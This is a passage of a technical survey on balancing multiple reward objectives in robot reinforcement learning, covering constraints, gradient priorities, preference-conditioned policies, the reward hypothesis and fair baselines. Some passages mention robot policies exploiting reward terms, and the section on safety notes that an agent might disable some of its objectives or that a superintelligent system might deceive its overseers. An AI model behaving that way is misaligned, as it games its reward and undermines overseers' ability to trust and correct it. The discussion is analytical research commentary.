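One answer is to use limits only where they make sense. Kim and colleagues kept torque and smoothness in the reward. *LoComposition* (2026), on four-legged walking, likewise uses constraints for operating limits and a reward term for energy. *ECO*, on a small humanoid called BRUCE, instead makes energy itself the constraint. In that study, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ECO*, used the Lagrangian method with one limit on motor energy and another on how much the left and right sides may differ.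 (The paper prints the rule for λ with the sign reversed, but describes the multiplier rising when energy use is too high.)

An ordinary PPO policy used about 100 joules in a 24-second episode, so they tried energy limits of 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 joules and chose 60 as the best trade-off between energy use and stability at 0.1 m/s. Faster walking needed higher limits of 70 joules at 0.15 m/s and 80 at 0.2 m/s. This search is still a form of tuning, but energy limits are easier to interpret than weights. Sixty joules over 24 seconds is 2.5 watts, which a designer can compare with what the battery can supply. For example, a robot that must walk for five hours on 20 watt-hours can use at most 4 watts on average. Smoothness is harder to limit this way unless the designer knows what acceleration would damage the robot or its load.

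On the real robot, the constrained policy used 1.75 watts at about 0.12 m/s, while PPO used 3.91 watts. Huang, Zhang and colleagues chose runs with similar speeds for this comparison. The difference was smaller in the training simulator, where the constrained policy used 2.20 watts and PPO used 3.13. The researchers also tried nine fixed energy penalties, with weights from 0.001 to 0.1. Low weights saved almost no energy, and high weights made the robot fall.

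It is surprising that every fixed weight failed, because the multiplier at the end of training is also a weight. One likely reason is that the multiplier starts at zero, so the robot can learn to walk before energy counts for much, as in staged training. The methods also differ in other ways. The constrained method discounts energy use by a factor of 0.90 per step and rewards by 0.994, whereas an energy penalty inside PPO's reward would normally share the reward's discount factor. The constrained method also enforces symmetry with a second multiplier, while the PPO baseline uses a fixed weight. A run with the same discounting and the final multipliers as fixed weights would show whether the gradual rise helped.

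Constraints and adaptive schedules are closely related in other work too. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses constraints to restate a walking problem that earlier researchers had solved by adapting the weight on effort during training.

Adding more limits made training worse on the humanoid robot BRUCE. Huang, Zhang and colleagues added constraints on self-collision, sliding feet and foot height, and set the new limits to values that their two-constraint policy had already reached. A policy that roughly met all five constraints therefore existed, but training did not find one. Episodes became much shorter, and no method met the self-collision limit. The researchers suggest that humanoids have less room for error than four-legged robots, and that constraints whose values differ greatly in size are hard to learn together. The first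 explanation is probably incomplete, because Kim and colleagues had trained a simulated Atlas, also a humanoid, with eleven constraints.

The best algorithm also differed between the two studies. Kim and colleagues got good results from a log barrier with limits that adapt to the policy. In *ECO*, the robot exceeded the energy limit when the barrier's coefficient was low and became overcautious when it was high, so the Lagrangian method worked better.

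Constraints can also complicate training. *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* (2026) criticises Lagrangian and similar methods for needing a separate value estimate for each limit. Kim and colleagues reduced this work by giving one network an output for each cost, and with ten constraints the cost estimates took about 10% of the computing time. The lunar paper favours a simpler method called Constraints as Terminations, which works with ordinary PPO. When the robot breaks a limit, the episode ends with some probability, and the robot loses the reward it would have earned later. Like any early termination, this discourages violations only if the expected reward from the rest of the episode is positive.

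### Giving the task priority in each update

Classical robot controllers have long ranked their goals by priority. For example, a humanoid's controller may use only arm movements that don't affect the robot's balance. This requires an accurate model of the robot. *Scalable Multi-Objective Robot Reinforcement Learning through Gradient Conflict Resolution* (Munn, Tidd and colleagues, 2025) brought a similar ranking to reinforcement learning with a method called GCR-PPO.

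A gradient is the direction in which a small change to the policy's parameters raises a quantity fastest. Ordinary PPO adds the reward terms first and follows the gradient of the total, which hides when one term cancels another. GCR-PPO combines the terms later.

1. The critic has one output per reward term, and each output estimates the future return from that term alone.
2. The program calculates a separate advantage for each term. It divides them all by one common number, which preserves the relative sizes that the designer's weights gave them.
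3. Each term gets its own PPO objective and its own gradient.
4. If a behaviour gradient points partly against a task gradient, the program removes the opposing part.
5. The program adds the gradients and updates the policy.

Two gradients conflict if the angle between them exceeds 90°, which makes their dot product negative. The correction to a behaviour gradient b that conflicts with a task gradient g is

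b ← b − (b · g / |g|²) g

Suppose the policy has two parameters, the task gradient is (1, 0) and the behaviour gradient is (−1, 1). Their plain sum is (0, 1), which makes no progress on the task. The dot product of the two gradients is −1, so the correction adds (1, 0) to the behaviour gradient, giving (0, 1). The corrected sum is (1, 1), which makes progress on the task.

PCGrad, an earlier method, has no priorities and corrects both gradients. The task gradient becomes (0.5, 0.5), and the sum of the two corrected gradients is (0.5, 1.5). The table shows how fast each term improves at the start of a step in each direction.

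| Method | Update | Task improvement | Behaviour improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | (0, 1) | 0 | 1 |
| Task has priority | (1, 1) | 1 | 0 |
| No priority (PCGrad) | (0.5, 1.5) | 0.5 | 1 |

The corrected updates are longer than the plain sum, so the table compares their directions better than their efficiency.

GCR-PPO corrects behaviour gradients only where they oppose the task. When two task terms or two behaviour terms conflict, it treats them equally, as PCGrad does. *Priority-Preserving Advantage Aggregation for Multi-Reward Policy Optimization* (2026) applies a related priority to language models, but combines the advantages rather than the gradients.

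With priorities, training no longer follows the designer's weighted sum. If the behaviour gradient were (−3, 1), the plain sum would be (−2, 1), but the corrected update would still be (1, 1). A small step in that direction lowers the weighted total, because under the designer's weights the loss in behaviour outweighs the gain in task progress.

The difference also affects where training stops. If the task gradient is (1, 0) and the behaviour gradient is (−1, 0), their plain sum is zero, so training stops at the balance the weights specify. GCR-PPO removes the whole behaviour gradient and keeps improving task performance. With exact gradients and one task term, behaviour terms would mainly affect the choice between policies that do the task about equally well. Noisy gradient estimates make this less strict in practice. Still, a designer who would accept a slightly later arrival for a much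 smoother ride cannot rely on the method to make that trade. Munn and colleagues acknowledge that it does not guarantee a policy on the Pareto front.

Priorities and limits suit different terms. In GCR-PPO, the task can override a behaviour term. A penalty that protects the motors may therefore be safer as a limit, which can override the task when broken, than as a low-priority reward.

### How GCR-PPO did against PPO

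Munn and colleagues compared GCR-PPO with PPO on 13 tasks from IsaacLab, a robot simulator, with ten seeds each. GCR-PPO had the higher average reward on ten tasks, and its mean gain was 4.6%. They measured gains by symmetric percentage change, which divides the difference between two scores by the average of the two.

The mean overstates the typical gain, since the median was 1.0%. Two tasks, a running humanoid and a Digit humanoid that walks while moving its arms, gained 19% and 34% and accounted for nearly nine-tenths of the mean. The other 11 tasks gained 0.6% on average. By the paper's tests, four tasks improved significantly and one, rough-terrain walking on a Unitree Go2, got significantly worse. Digit's result varied widely between seeds, at 33.1 ± 11.4 compared with 23.5 ± 3.8 for PPO.

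The paper gives a p-value of 0.046 for the new method winning ten of 13 tasks. This is the probability of ten or more wins if each method were equally likely to win each task. The test is one-sided, so it ignores the possibility that the new method is worse. The two-sided p-value is 0.092, above the usual threshold of 0.05.

The pattern across tasks is stronger evidence that removing conflict helps than the number of wins is. Tasks with more conflict tended to gain more, with a rank correlation of 0.736 between the gain and the average number of conflicting pairs of terms. All four tasks with more than three conflicting pairs gained at least 3.5%, and none of the other nine gained more than 1.2%. Tasks with more conflict also tend to have more reward terms, so some other effect of having many terms could contribute.

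Munn and colleagues argue that IsaacLab favours PPO because its designers tuned the rewards for that algorithm. Munn's team therefore built two suites of tasks with extra objectives. In one, a running humanoid earned bonuses for keeping its energy use, stride, hip height and arm position within chosen ranges. GCR-PPO earned more reward than PPO in every combination of objectives, with an average symmetric change of 79.7%. If both methods' rewards are positive, that is about 2.3 times PPO's reward. But the team reports gains of up to 542%, and a symmetric change can exceed 200% only if one of the rewards is negative. The average may therefore exaggerate the typical improvement. In the other suite, a humanoid threw a ball, and the gain was only 2.6%.

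They also removed parts of the method to see which ones mattered.

| Version | Gain over PPO, IsaacLab | Gain over PPO, custom suites |
|---|---|---|
| Separate critic outputs only | 2.1% | −12.0% |
| Gradient correction without priorities | 4.8% | −17.3% |
| Full GCR-PPO | 4.6% | 41.2% |

On IsaacLab, the version without priorities did as well as the full method, so those tasks give no evidence that ranking the terms helps. On the custom suites, though, removing priorities cut the gain on running from 79.7% to 30.5% and left throwing 65% below PPO. The paper describes the objectives added to the throwing task, including energy, as task objectives. If the program ranked them that way, priority protected them from the smoothing penalties, and a designer who put energy among the behaviour terms might get a different result.

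Another group also found that correcting gradients without priorities can hurt the task. In *One Policy, Many Styles*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated humanoid to walk in a set direction while a user adjusted five aspects of its style. Over three seeds, the task reward was 0.393 with PCGrad, compared with 0.761 with a plain weighted sum. However, changing one aspect of style disturbed the others less than half as much with PCGrad.

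The gradient correction probably did not cause most of that loss, because two other versions with separate critics but no correction scored 0.409 and 0.414. In a second simulation framework, the same two versions came within about 1% of the plain sum on the task, so the loss seems to depend on the robot or the training program. Huang, Chen and colleagues did not test a version that gives the task priority. Anyone trying GCR-PPO on a new robot should also train with separate critic outputs and no correction, to see which change caused any gain or loss.

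The correction also takes time. The number of pairs to check grows roughly with the square of the number of terms, from 45 pairs for 10 terms to 190 for 20. In the worst case, GCR-PPO took 54% longer to train than PPO, or about 47 extra minutes. That is a modest amount of time if it saves even one round of tuning by hand, but the correction had almost no benefit on tasks with little conflict.

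## Can a robot learn many trade-offs at once instead of one?

Designers usually fix weights, limits and priorities before training, so changing them means training again. A preference-conditioned policy avoids this by taking the weights as an input, along with the robot's sensor readings. The robot trains with many different weights. Afterwards, the user can change the weights to make the robot move more quickly or more gently, using the same network.

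The robot systems described here train such policies with versions of PPO, in roughly these steps.

1. At the start of an episode, the program draws a random list of weights, w. The weights are usually non-negative and add up to 1.
2. The policy chooses each action from the robot's state and w.
3. The critic estimates a separate return for each objective, and the program calculates a separate advantage for each.
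4. The program multiplies each advantage by its weight, adds the results and updates the policy.

### Measuring a set of trade-offs

If J(π) is the list of a policy's expected returns, with one number per objective, the Pareto front is the set of all J(π) for which no other policy π′ has

Jᵢ(π′) ≥ Jᵢ(π) for every objective i, and Jᵢ(π′) > Jᵢ(π) for at least one.

Weighted sums miss any part of the front that lies in a dent.

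Researchers often compare learned fronts by their hypervolume. With two objectives, this is the area between the outcomes and a reference point that the researcher chooses. The four invented policies from the earlier example had task and smoothness returns of (100, −60) for A, (80, −25) for B, (0, 0) for C and (60, −20) for D. With a reference point of (0, −100), the area divides into three strips.

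| Task return | Best smoothness available | Area |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 60 | −20 (D) | 60 × 80 = 4,800 |
| 60 to 80 | −25 (B) | 20 × 75 = 1,500 |
| 80 to 100 | −60 (A) | 20 × 40 = 800 |

The hypervolume is 7,100. Without D it would be 6,800, so D adds 300 even though no weighted sum selects it. Huang and colleagues, who trained a humanoid with adjustable walking styles, also report expected utility, the average score over sampled weights. D would add nothing to that average if the user always picked the highest-scoring policy.

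Hypervolume depends on the choice of reference point. The idle policy, C, adds nothing to the hypervolume of 7,100 when the reference point's task return is 0, but it would add 1,000 if that return were −50. A method can therefore increase its hypervolume by learning to stand still if the reference point's task return is set low enough.

### Tuning a robot after training

Alegre and colleagues trained AMOR on seven objectives. Six measure how closely a character follows a reference motion, and the seventh measures smoothness. Every objective includes the same bonus for staying upright. The objectives' weights add up to 1, so the total bonus is the same at every setting and the user cannot accidentally switch it off.

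Training took about five days per character on one graphics processor. The team then tuned a two-legged robot to perform a double pirouette by changing the weights on the robot itself. No constant setting was enough, because the robot needed a high weight on velocity at the start to build up spin and more weight on smoothness at the end. Tuning took about a day, and the robot then performed motions that an earlier fixed-weight controller could not.

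This flexibility reduced performance at equal weights, where ordinary PPO trained only on those weights learned faster and earned more reward than AMOR. Alegre and colleagues expect longer training to narrow the gap. They also tested 8,192 weight settings and found that none of the resulting outcomes dominated another. This is weak evidence that AMOR is close to the true Pareto front, because an outcome needs to be only slightly better on one of the seven objectives to avoid being dominated by another. PPO's higher reward suggests that better policies exist, at least near equal weights.

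A second policy can also choose AMOR's weights from moment to moment. In simulation, this reduced the average joint error from 10.02° with equal weights to 9.55°. The paper does not compare this method with hand-tuned weights.

### Six objectives in two hours

Five days is a long time for a designer to wait before discovering that an objective is missing. *MO-Playground* (Janwani, Novoseller and colleagues, 2026) presents a set of simulated tasks that run on a graphics processor, along with an algorithm for them called MORLAX. MORLAX trains a hypernetwork, a network that outputs the parameters of another network, rather than one large policy that takes the objective weights as input. Given a list of weights, the hypernetwork produces a policy for that trade-off.

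MORLAX also changes how training samples the weights. If weights are drawn evenly from all combinations that add up to 1, the chance that a particular weight exceeds 0.9 is one in ten with two objectives and one in 100,000 with six, so a robot with many objectives would almost never practise the extremes. MORLAX therefore reserves some episodes for settings that put all the weight on one objective.

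The team compared MORLAX with AMOR and with HYPER-MORL, an earlier hypernetwork method that runs on ordinary processors. The table shows how long each method took to reach the same hypervolume.

| Task | MORLAX | AMOR | HYPER-MORL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah | 144 s | 54 s | 4,955 s |
| Walker | 143 s | 1,420 s | 4,454 s |
| Ant | 506 s | 1,772 s | 13,339 s |
| Hopper | 53 s | 1,013 s | 12,728 s |
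| Humanoid | 92 s | 1,365 s | 25,050 s |

MORLAX was 26 to 271 times as fast as HYPER-MORL and up to 19 times as fast as AMOR, although AMOR was faster on Cheetah. These ratios compare the time each method took to reach the lowest final hypervolume of the three, so they depend on that target. On the humanoid, HYPER-MORL set the target, so the factor of 271 compares the time it took to reach its own final hypervolume with the minute and a half MORLAX took to match it. MORLAX reached its own best hypervolume, about seven times HYPER-MORL's best, in 1,866 seconds, which was 13 times faster than HYPER-MORL reached its best. Faster simulation explains much of the advantage. On Cheetah, MORLAX processed 22.8 times as many steps per second as HYPER-MORL, which accounts for most of its 34-fold speed-up.

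Janwani and colleagues then trained a simulated BRUCE, the small humanoid from the energy-limit experiments, on six objectives: following the commanded body motion, following reference joint angles, swinging the arms, keeping the arms rigid, saving energy and moving smoothly. BRUCE walked faster and more efficiently when it swung its arms than when it kept them rigid. A designer who penalised arm movement to save energy would have missed this. Training took about 2 hours and 11 minutes, which is only roughly comparable with AMOR's five days because the robots and tasks differ and BRUCE could draw on a library of ready-made gaits.

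### Obeying commands or yielding to a push

Some objectives oppose each other directly. If an operator commands a humanoid to walk forward while someone pulls it back, it cannot fully obey both. Leng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Preference-Conditioned Multi-Objective RL for Integrated Command Tracking and Force Compliance*, made the two comparable by converting force into an equivalent speed:

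r_command = exp(−|v − v_c|²/σ)

r_force = exp(−|v − kF|²/σ)

Here v is the robot's velocity, v_c is the commanded velocity, F is the outside force, and k is a fixed conversion factor. The weights on the two rewards add up to 2. The other reward terms, such as those for energy and stability, form a third group whose weight never falls below 1 during training.

In simulation, the researchers pushed the robot for one second every five seconds, in random directions, and counted how often it stayed up for 20 seconds. Each figure comes from 20 trials. The baseline had the same network design and also practised with random pushes, but it earned no reward for yielding.

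| Push | Baseline | Commands only | Equal weights | Yielding only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 N | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 40 N | 45% | 90% | 85% | 100% |
| 50 N | 0% | 35% | 50% | 50% |

The "commands only" setting gives no weight to yielding, yet it did much better than the baseline. The network may have learned how to recover balance by practicing yielding in other episodes.

On a real adult-size humanoid, the Booster T1, a person could lead the robot by hand with about 10 N of force when it was set to yield. Leading the baseline took more than 25 N, and the force often exceeded the gauge's 30 N limit. This is good evidence for rewarding compliance but weaker evidence for preference conditioning, since a fixed reward for yielding might have worked as well. Leng and colleagues did train one policy with fixed equal weights and found it less robust. This may be because its goals conflicted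 in every episode, while the conditioned policy also trained on episodes in which one goal clearly came first.

### Carrying loose boxes

*Transporting Unsecured Stacked Payloads with a Quadrupedal Robot via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Namura, Hiromoto and colleagues, 2026) trains a four-legged Unitree Go2 to carry two stacked boxes on a flat board with no raised edges. The robot has no sensor for the boxes. The method, PAMORT, sorts 23 reward terms into a "move" group and a "payload" group, and the preference sets the balance between the two. The designer still has to choose the weights within each group by hand, and these stay fixed.

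A curriculum that adjusts the terrain has to take the preference into account. A robot told to protect its boxes walks slowly on purpose, and an ordinary curriculum would treat the short distance as failure. PAMORT instead calculates

c = c_move^(w_move) × c_payload^(w_payload)

where c_move measures progress along the course and c_payload measures progress before the first box falls. The terrain gets harder if c is at least 0.8 and easier if it is 0.5 or less. Suppose a robot has scores of 0.5 for movement and 1 for payload. With a weight of 0.2 on movement, c is 0.87 and the terrain gets harder. With a weight of 0.8, c is 0.57 and the terrain stays the same.

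Namura and colleagues tested 21 evenly spaced preferences. They ran 50 trials of each preference at each of ten difficulty levels on six types of terrain, or 63,000 trials in all. They also trained four ordinary policies with different fixed weights, and all four came close to part of PAMORT's front. PAMORT used eight graphics processors and each ordinary policy used four, for the same number of training iterations. One PAMORT run therefore needed about half the computing of the four ordinary runs combined, and it covered more trade-offs.

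When the payload weight was below 0.4, the robot often dropped its boxes and did worse on both objectives. This is probably because dropping a box ended the episode in these tests but not in training, where the robot could keep earning movement reward.

A second policy then learned to adjust the weights every 0.08 seconds. Across loads of zero to three boxes, the complete system succeeded in 69.9% of simulated trials, compared with 67.1% for an ordinary policy. The best constant weights for each terrain and load, chosen in hindsight, gave 73.8%, so the second policy's main benefit was that nobody had to search for those weights.

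On the real robot, PAMORT succeeded in 68 of 80 trials and the ordinary policy in 54. Nearly all of the difference came from slopes, where PAMORT succeeded in 37 of 40 trials and the ordinary policy in 24. On steps the counts were 31 and 30. The advantage on slopes was larger than expected from the simulations, so the test would be worth repeating with more than one trained copy of each policy.

### What adjustable weights leave unsolved

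Training on many weights does not repair a bad reward term, because the robot can learn each exploit at the weights that favour it. MORLAX trains on extreme weights by design, and Janwani and colleagues mention policies that save energy by staying still. The Chalmers mobile robot might learn to reach its goal when the behaviour weight is low and to linger nearby when it is high. A user could at least find where the behaviour changes by adjusting the weight and watching the robot, without retraining it.

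Some reward terms should probably stay outside the user's control. In PAMORT, the penalty for exceeding joint limits belongs to the "move" group, so setting the payload weight to 1 removes the penalty from training. *PCHC* (2026), another preference-conditioned method for humanoids, enforces the essential task constraints at every preference.

Someone also has to choose the weights. *Interpreting Context-Aware Human Preferences for Multi-Objective Robot Navigation* (2026) describes a system that sets them based on a user's spoken or written feedback and the robot's surroundings. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Foundation Pareto Flow Policy for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, let users type phrases such as "run economically". Their training phrases came from fixed templates based on the numerical weights, so what the robot does when told to run "economically" may not match what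 the user means. A second policy can choose the weights instead, but someone must still choose the weights in the reward that trains it. PAMORT's adjuster, for example, learns from a reward that combines speed tracking and box stability using fixed weights.

Adding objectives makes the front much harder to cover. At PAMORT's spacing of 0.05, two objectives give 21 settings, three give 231, four give 1,771 and six give 53,130. A network can interpolate between settings, but testing them all soon becomes impractical. Park and Sung (2025) report in *Reward Dimension Reduction for Scalable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* that most existing methods target two to four objectives. Their method compresses a longer list of rewards into a shorter one, and they tested it with up to sixteen rewards.

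*GraphAllocBench* (2026), a resource-allocation benchmark, gives a more hopeful result. Performance stayed fairly stable when the number of objectives quadrupled, given a large enough network and enough training. However, each objective depended on its own product, and the test measured only how much of the available resources the policy used. A robot's objectives are harder to separate because they all depend on the same joints.

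### Can one number be enough?

Preference-conditioned robots keep their rewards separate, but each update still maximises one weighted sum of them. *Multi-objective Reinforcement learning from AI Feedback* (2024) points out that a problem with a fixed weighted sum can always be rewritten with a single reward. The same is true when the weights vary, if the weights are treated as part of the robot's state. The success of these robots therefore doesn't settle a long-running dispute over whether some goals need more than a single reward.

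Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis is that every goal can be understood as maximising the expected sum of a single number received over time. *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021), which Sutton co-wrote, went further and proposed that intelligence can be understood as serving reward maximisation.

Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) disagree in *Scalar reward is not enough*. They quote Silver's group as writing that a single reward can represent weighted combinations of objectives, and reply that such combinations miss some trade-offs. A single number also cannot express a strict priority, such as avoiding collisions before considering speed. An agent that receives each reward separately can learn about several trade-offs at once and so prepare for a change in priorities, which an agent that receives only the total cannot do. They add that animals have separate drives,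 such as hunger and thirst, whose relative importance changes with the animal's condition.

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) describes a goal as a set of preferences between outcomes, where an outcome can be a gamble over possible histories. It shows that a single reward is enough exactly when those preferences satisfy five conditions.

- Completeness: for any two outcomes, the designer prefers one or is indifferent.
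- Transitivity: a designer who prefers X to Y and Y to Z also prefers X to Z.
- Independence: a designer who prefers X to Y still does so when each is mixed, in the same proportion, with any third outcome.
- Continuity: if Y ranks between X and Z, some gamble between X and Z is exactly as good as Y.
- Temporal γ-indifference: adding the same step to the start of two histories multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a factor from 0 to 1, which depends only on that step.

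If and only if all five hold, there is a reward r and a discount factor γ for each step t such that the value u of a history satisfies

u(t followed by h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

and the designer always prefers the outcome with the higher expected value. Bowling and colleagues have also published the theorem in Lean, a language in which a computer checks proofs.

A limit on an average violates the independence condition. Under the earlier limit of 22 on average smoothness loss, the designer prefers D (60, −20) to B (80, −25) because B exceeds the limit. Suppose the robot then idles in half its episodes. The averages become (30, −10) with D and (40, −12.5) with B. Both meet the limit, so the designer now prefers B. No single reward can produce both preferences. A strict priority, such as avoiding collisions before saving time, violates the continuity condition, because even a tiny chance of a collision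 outweighs any gain in speed.

The fifth condition rules out goals that depend on earlier choices. Suppose a robot passes through two corridors and must keep to the same side in both, either left or right. A reward based only on the current corridor and side cannot favour both consistent policies over both mixed ones, because the returns of the two consistent policies add up to the same total as those of the two mixed ones. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) proved that some tasks cannot be expressed by such a reward. In this example, adding the robot's earlier choice to its state makes a suitable reward possible.

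*Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) argues that having many drives, such as hunger and thirst, does not refute the reward hypothesis, because a weighting that changes with circumstances can be made part of the state. Goals with limits are harder to handle this way.

For robots, the answer to this dispute depends on whether a limit is absolute. A single reward may express the goal well enough if the designer would accept slightly more energy use for a much faster trip, but the designer needs a constraint if no gain in speed could justify exceeding the energy limit.

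### Is it safer to keep objectives separate?

Vamplew and colleagues also argue that a single reward is dangerous in a very capable system, even if it could produce intelligence. Silver's group had imagined an agent that earns a point for each round pebble it collects and ends up inventing technology and building a company to collect more pebbles. Vamplew and colleagues compare this to the paperclip maximiser, a thought experiment in which a superintelligent machine consumes all available resources to make paperclips.

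Their alternative assumes that designers will get the trade-off wrong at first. The system learns policies for many trade-offs, an overseer selects one, and people review what happens. If the result is bad, the overseer can often choose another policy without retraining. The system can also explain a decision by showing which trade-off it used and what another would have produced.

Smith, Pihlakas and Klassert, in *A brief review of the reasons multi-objective RL could be important*, add that each objective can protect against excesses in the others. They favour formulas that magnify losses. For example, if each score x becomes 1 − e^(−x), scores of 10 and −3 add up to about −18, while scores of 3 and 2 add up to about 1.8. The second pair therefore ranks higher, although a plain sum would favour the first by 7 to 5.

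One reader replied that the method is still ordinary reinforcement learning with a more complicated objective, since its formula produces one number. The reader still saw advantages in keeping the scores separate, because people can inspect them and change the formula while the system is running. Smith and colleagues answered that their method combines the scores when the agent chooses an action, not while it learns.

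Training a robot on many trade-offs lets a designer change the trade-off while the robot is running, and AMOR and PAMORT have shown that this works on real machines. Inspecting the reward terms is a weak reason on its own to change the training method, because a designer can already log each term for an ordinary robot.

Smith and colleagues acknowledge that one objective will dominate unless all have comparable scales. They also note that the number of ways objectives can combine grows exponentially, which may make behaviour harder to predict, and that an agent with conflicting objectives might have an incentive to disable some of them. Vamplew and colleagues concede that a superintelligent system might deceive its overseers or reason in ways they cannot follow.

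Whether objectives protect against each other also depends on what they measure. Bora's humanoid twisted its waist to the limit because no reward term covered the waist, and keeping the other terms separate would not have revealed the problem. Objectives can also favour the same exploit. For example, the mobile robot's speed and smoothness terms would both reward it for circling near its goal.

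## What makes a comparison with a baseline fair?

A method can beat its baseline without training better policies if the researchers chose a score that suits it, gave the baseline poor settings, or did only a few runs and got lucky.

The usual score is total reward, which the training program calculates anyway. It measures how well a method optimises the reward, but a policy that exploits the reward also scores well. A method can also earn less reward than its baseline yet reach the goal at least as often, as staged TD3 did on the mobile robot in the 2026 tests by Freitag and colleagues.

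Munn and colleagues used total reward both to evaluate their gradient method, GCR-PPO, and to choose a training setting. Comparing total reward is a reasonable way to test whether GCR-PPO optimises a given reward better than PPO. But the total doesn't show whether a gain came from the task terms or the behaviour terms, which GCR-PPO is designed to treat differently.

### Measures to report beside the reward

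The most important figure for a navigation robot is its success rate. Splitting the failures into collisions and timeouts also helps, because a robot that stops short of its goal does less damage than one that hits someone. The Chalmers robot's reward has no collision penalty, so its crashes have to be counted separately.

Wang and colleagues, who trained a teacher to adjust reward weights, averaged travel time over successful trials only, which can favor a robot that fails on longer trips. Suppose one robot completes a 10-second trip and a 30-second trip, and another completes only the short one. Their average times are 20 and 10 seconds, so the worse robot looks twice as fast. Comparing times only on trips that both robots completed avoids this. The paper's physical results also give the random-weights policy a time of 8.68 ± 2.88 seconds, although that policy succeeded only once. A single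 time has no spread, so the figure must include something else.

A common measure of path efficiency is success weighted by path length (SPL):

SPL = (1/N) Σ Sᵢ · ℓᵢ / max(pᵢ, ℓᵢ)

Here N is the number of trials, Sᵢ is 1 if trial i succeeds and 0 if it fails, ℓᵢ is the length of the shortest possible path and pᵢ is the distance the robot travelled. If a robot takes the shortest path in the first trial, drives 12.5 m in the second when the shortest path is 10 m, and fails the third, its SPL is (1 + 0.8 + 0)/3 = 0.6. A robot that takes the shortest path in 60% of trials and fails the rest also scores 0.6, so SPL cannot replace the success rate.

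A low efficiency score may also have a good reason. In a real-world test in *Autonomous Embodied Agents* (2025), a robot took 33 steps to reach a goal in the same room when 23 would have been enough. Its efficiency, calculated with steps instead of distance, is 0.70. The robot needed the extra steps to turn and look around before it could plan a route.

Energy needs a similar adjustment because an idle robot uses very little. One option is to divide the energy used in all trials by the number of successes. A robot that uses 1,000 joules in ten trials and succeeds in nine uses about 111 joules per success. Another that uses 400 joules and succeeds in two uses 200 joules per success.

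A comparison should also report each reward term separately, before weighting. Readers can then apply their own weights and see whether a method gained reward by driving more smoothly while reaching its destination less often.

### The weight used for scoring

When policies differ in both task performance and behaviour, the weight used to score them can determine which one scores higher. For the two invented policies below, each score is the task return plus the behaviour return times the scoring weight.

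| Policy | Trips completed | Task return | Behaviour return | Score at 0.5 | Score at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brisk | 80% | 80 | −40 | 60 | 40 |
| Gentle | 50% | 50 | −5 | 47.5 | 45 |

The brisk policy scores higher at any weight below 30/35, or about 0.86, and the gentle one scores higher above it. A researcher could reverse the result by changing the weight, without retraining either policy. If one policy is better on both returns, no positive weight can reverse the order, which is another reason to report the returns separately.

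Comparing policies trained at different weights is also a problem, because identical driving earns a different total reward at each weight. Freitag and colleagues therefore scored such policies at one common weight. In 2024, they used 0.1 for the mobile robot, whatever its training weight, and 1 for the control problems. In the 2026 tests of different weights, they used 0.5.

A common weight makes the totals comparable, but it favours policies trained for similar trade-offs. For instance, a policy trained with no effort penalty was not trained to save effort. This matters less when comparing a staged policy with a baseline trained at the same weight, since both are at the same disadvantage. On the mobile robot, the choice of 0.1 probably did not decide the ranking either, because the policies differed mainly in how often the robots arrived.

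The training weight that gives the highest score may also differ from the weight used in the score. On the mobile robot, both staged methods scored highest when trained with a weight of about 0.2, although the score used 0.1. A designer who can choose the training weight should therefore compare each method at its own best weight.

### Choosing and tuning the baseline

Training on the same reward from the start is the natural baseline for a new training method, and all three main studies included it. The table also lists some stronger or more informative comparisons.

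| Comparison | Freitag and colleagues | Wang and colleagues | Munn and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same reward terms, fixed weights | Yes | Yes, expert weights | Yes |
| Baseline trained at several weights | Yes, eight in 2024 and four in 2026 | No | No |
| Randomly changing weights | No | Yes | No |
| Classical planner | No | Yes, in simulation | No |

Testing a baseline with several sets of weights reduces the risk that it does poorly only because its weights were badly chosen. The study of energy limits on the humanoid BRUCE, for example, tested nine fixed energy penalties. Comparing a method with a baseline that changes its weights at random helps show whether the method works because it chooses weights well or only because it changes them.

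The planner in Wang and colleagues' study was model predictive path integral control (MPPI). It simulates many random variations of the robot's controls over the next two seconds and averages them, giving more weight to those with lower cost. The robot carries out the first control, and then MPPI plans again. Because MPPI needs no training, comparing a learned policy with it shows whether the training was worthwhile. On the off-road course, MPPI beat the policy trained with expert weights, which suggests that those weights were a weak baseline. But Wang and colleagues ran MPPI with standard settings, and tuning might have improved it too.

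A comparison also needs low and high reference points. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2023) recommends including a random policy and an "oracle" that has information the learner lacks. When the reward penalizes effort, a motionless robot is at least as useful a reference, since a baseline that scores no better has probably learned to stand still.

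Equal training is harder to define. Freitag and colleagues gave the staged methods and their baselines the same number of steps, which is fair if data is the main constraint. GCR-PPO takes longer to train than PPO, so with a fast simulator, PPO could have been trained for more steps or tuned further in the same time.

Researchers also know their own method best and tend to tune it more. Patterson and colleagues illustrate this with DQN, a standard algorithm, on a simulated lunar lander. With settings borrowed from another task, DQN looked much worse than a supposedly new algorithm, but it improved greatly after retuning. They recommend, at minimum, trying the same number of combinations of settings for each method. For example, researchers could try six values for a method with one setting, and three values of one setting with two of the other for a method with two.

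Munn and colleagues took reasonable care to make their comparison fair. For each method and task, they searched the same range of values for the coefficient that encourages random actions, using three seeds and half the usual training time. The other settings were the simulator's defaults for PPO, which if anything favoured the baseline. For both methods, they reran the few runs (at most 2%) in which numerical problems led to abnormally low rewards, though a user would still face such failures.

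The best of many noisy scores also overstates true performance. If 20 settings are equally good and their scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 10 points, the best will look about 19 points better than it is. *RLDISCOVER* (2026), which uses language models to evolve training algorithms, retested its selected programs and found lower scores on seven of nine tasks. *Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune Them* (2023) recommends tuning on several seeds and testing on different ones.

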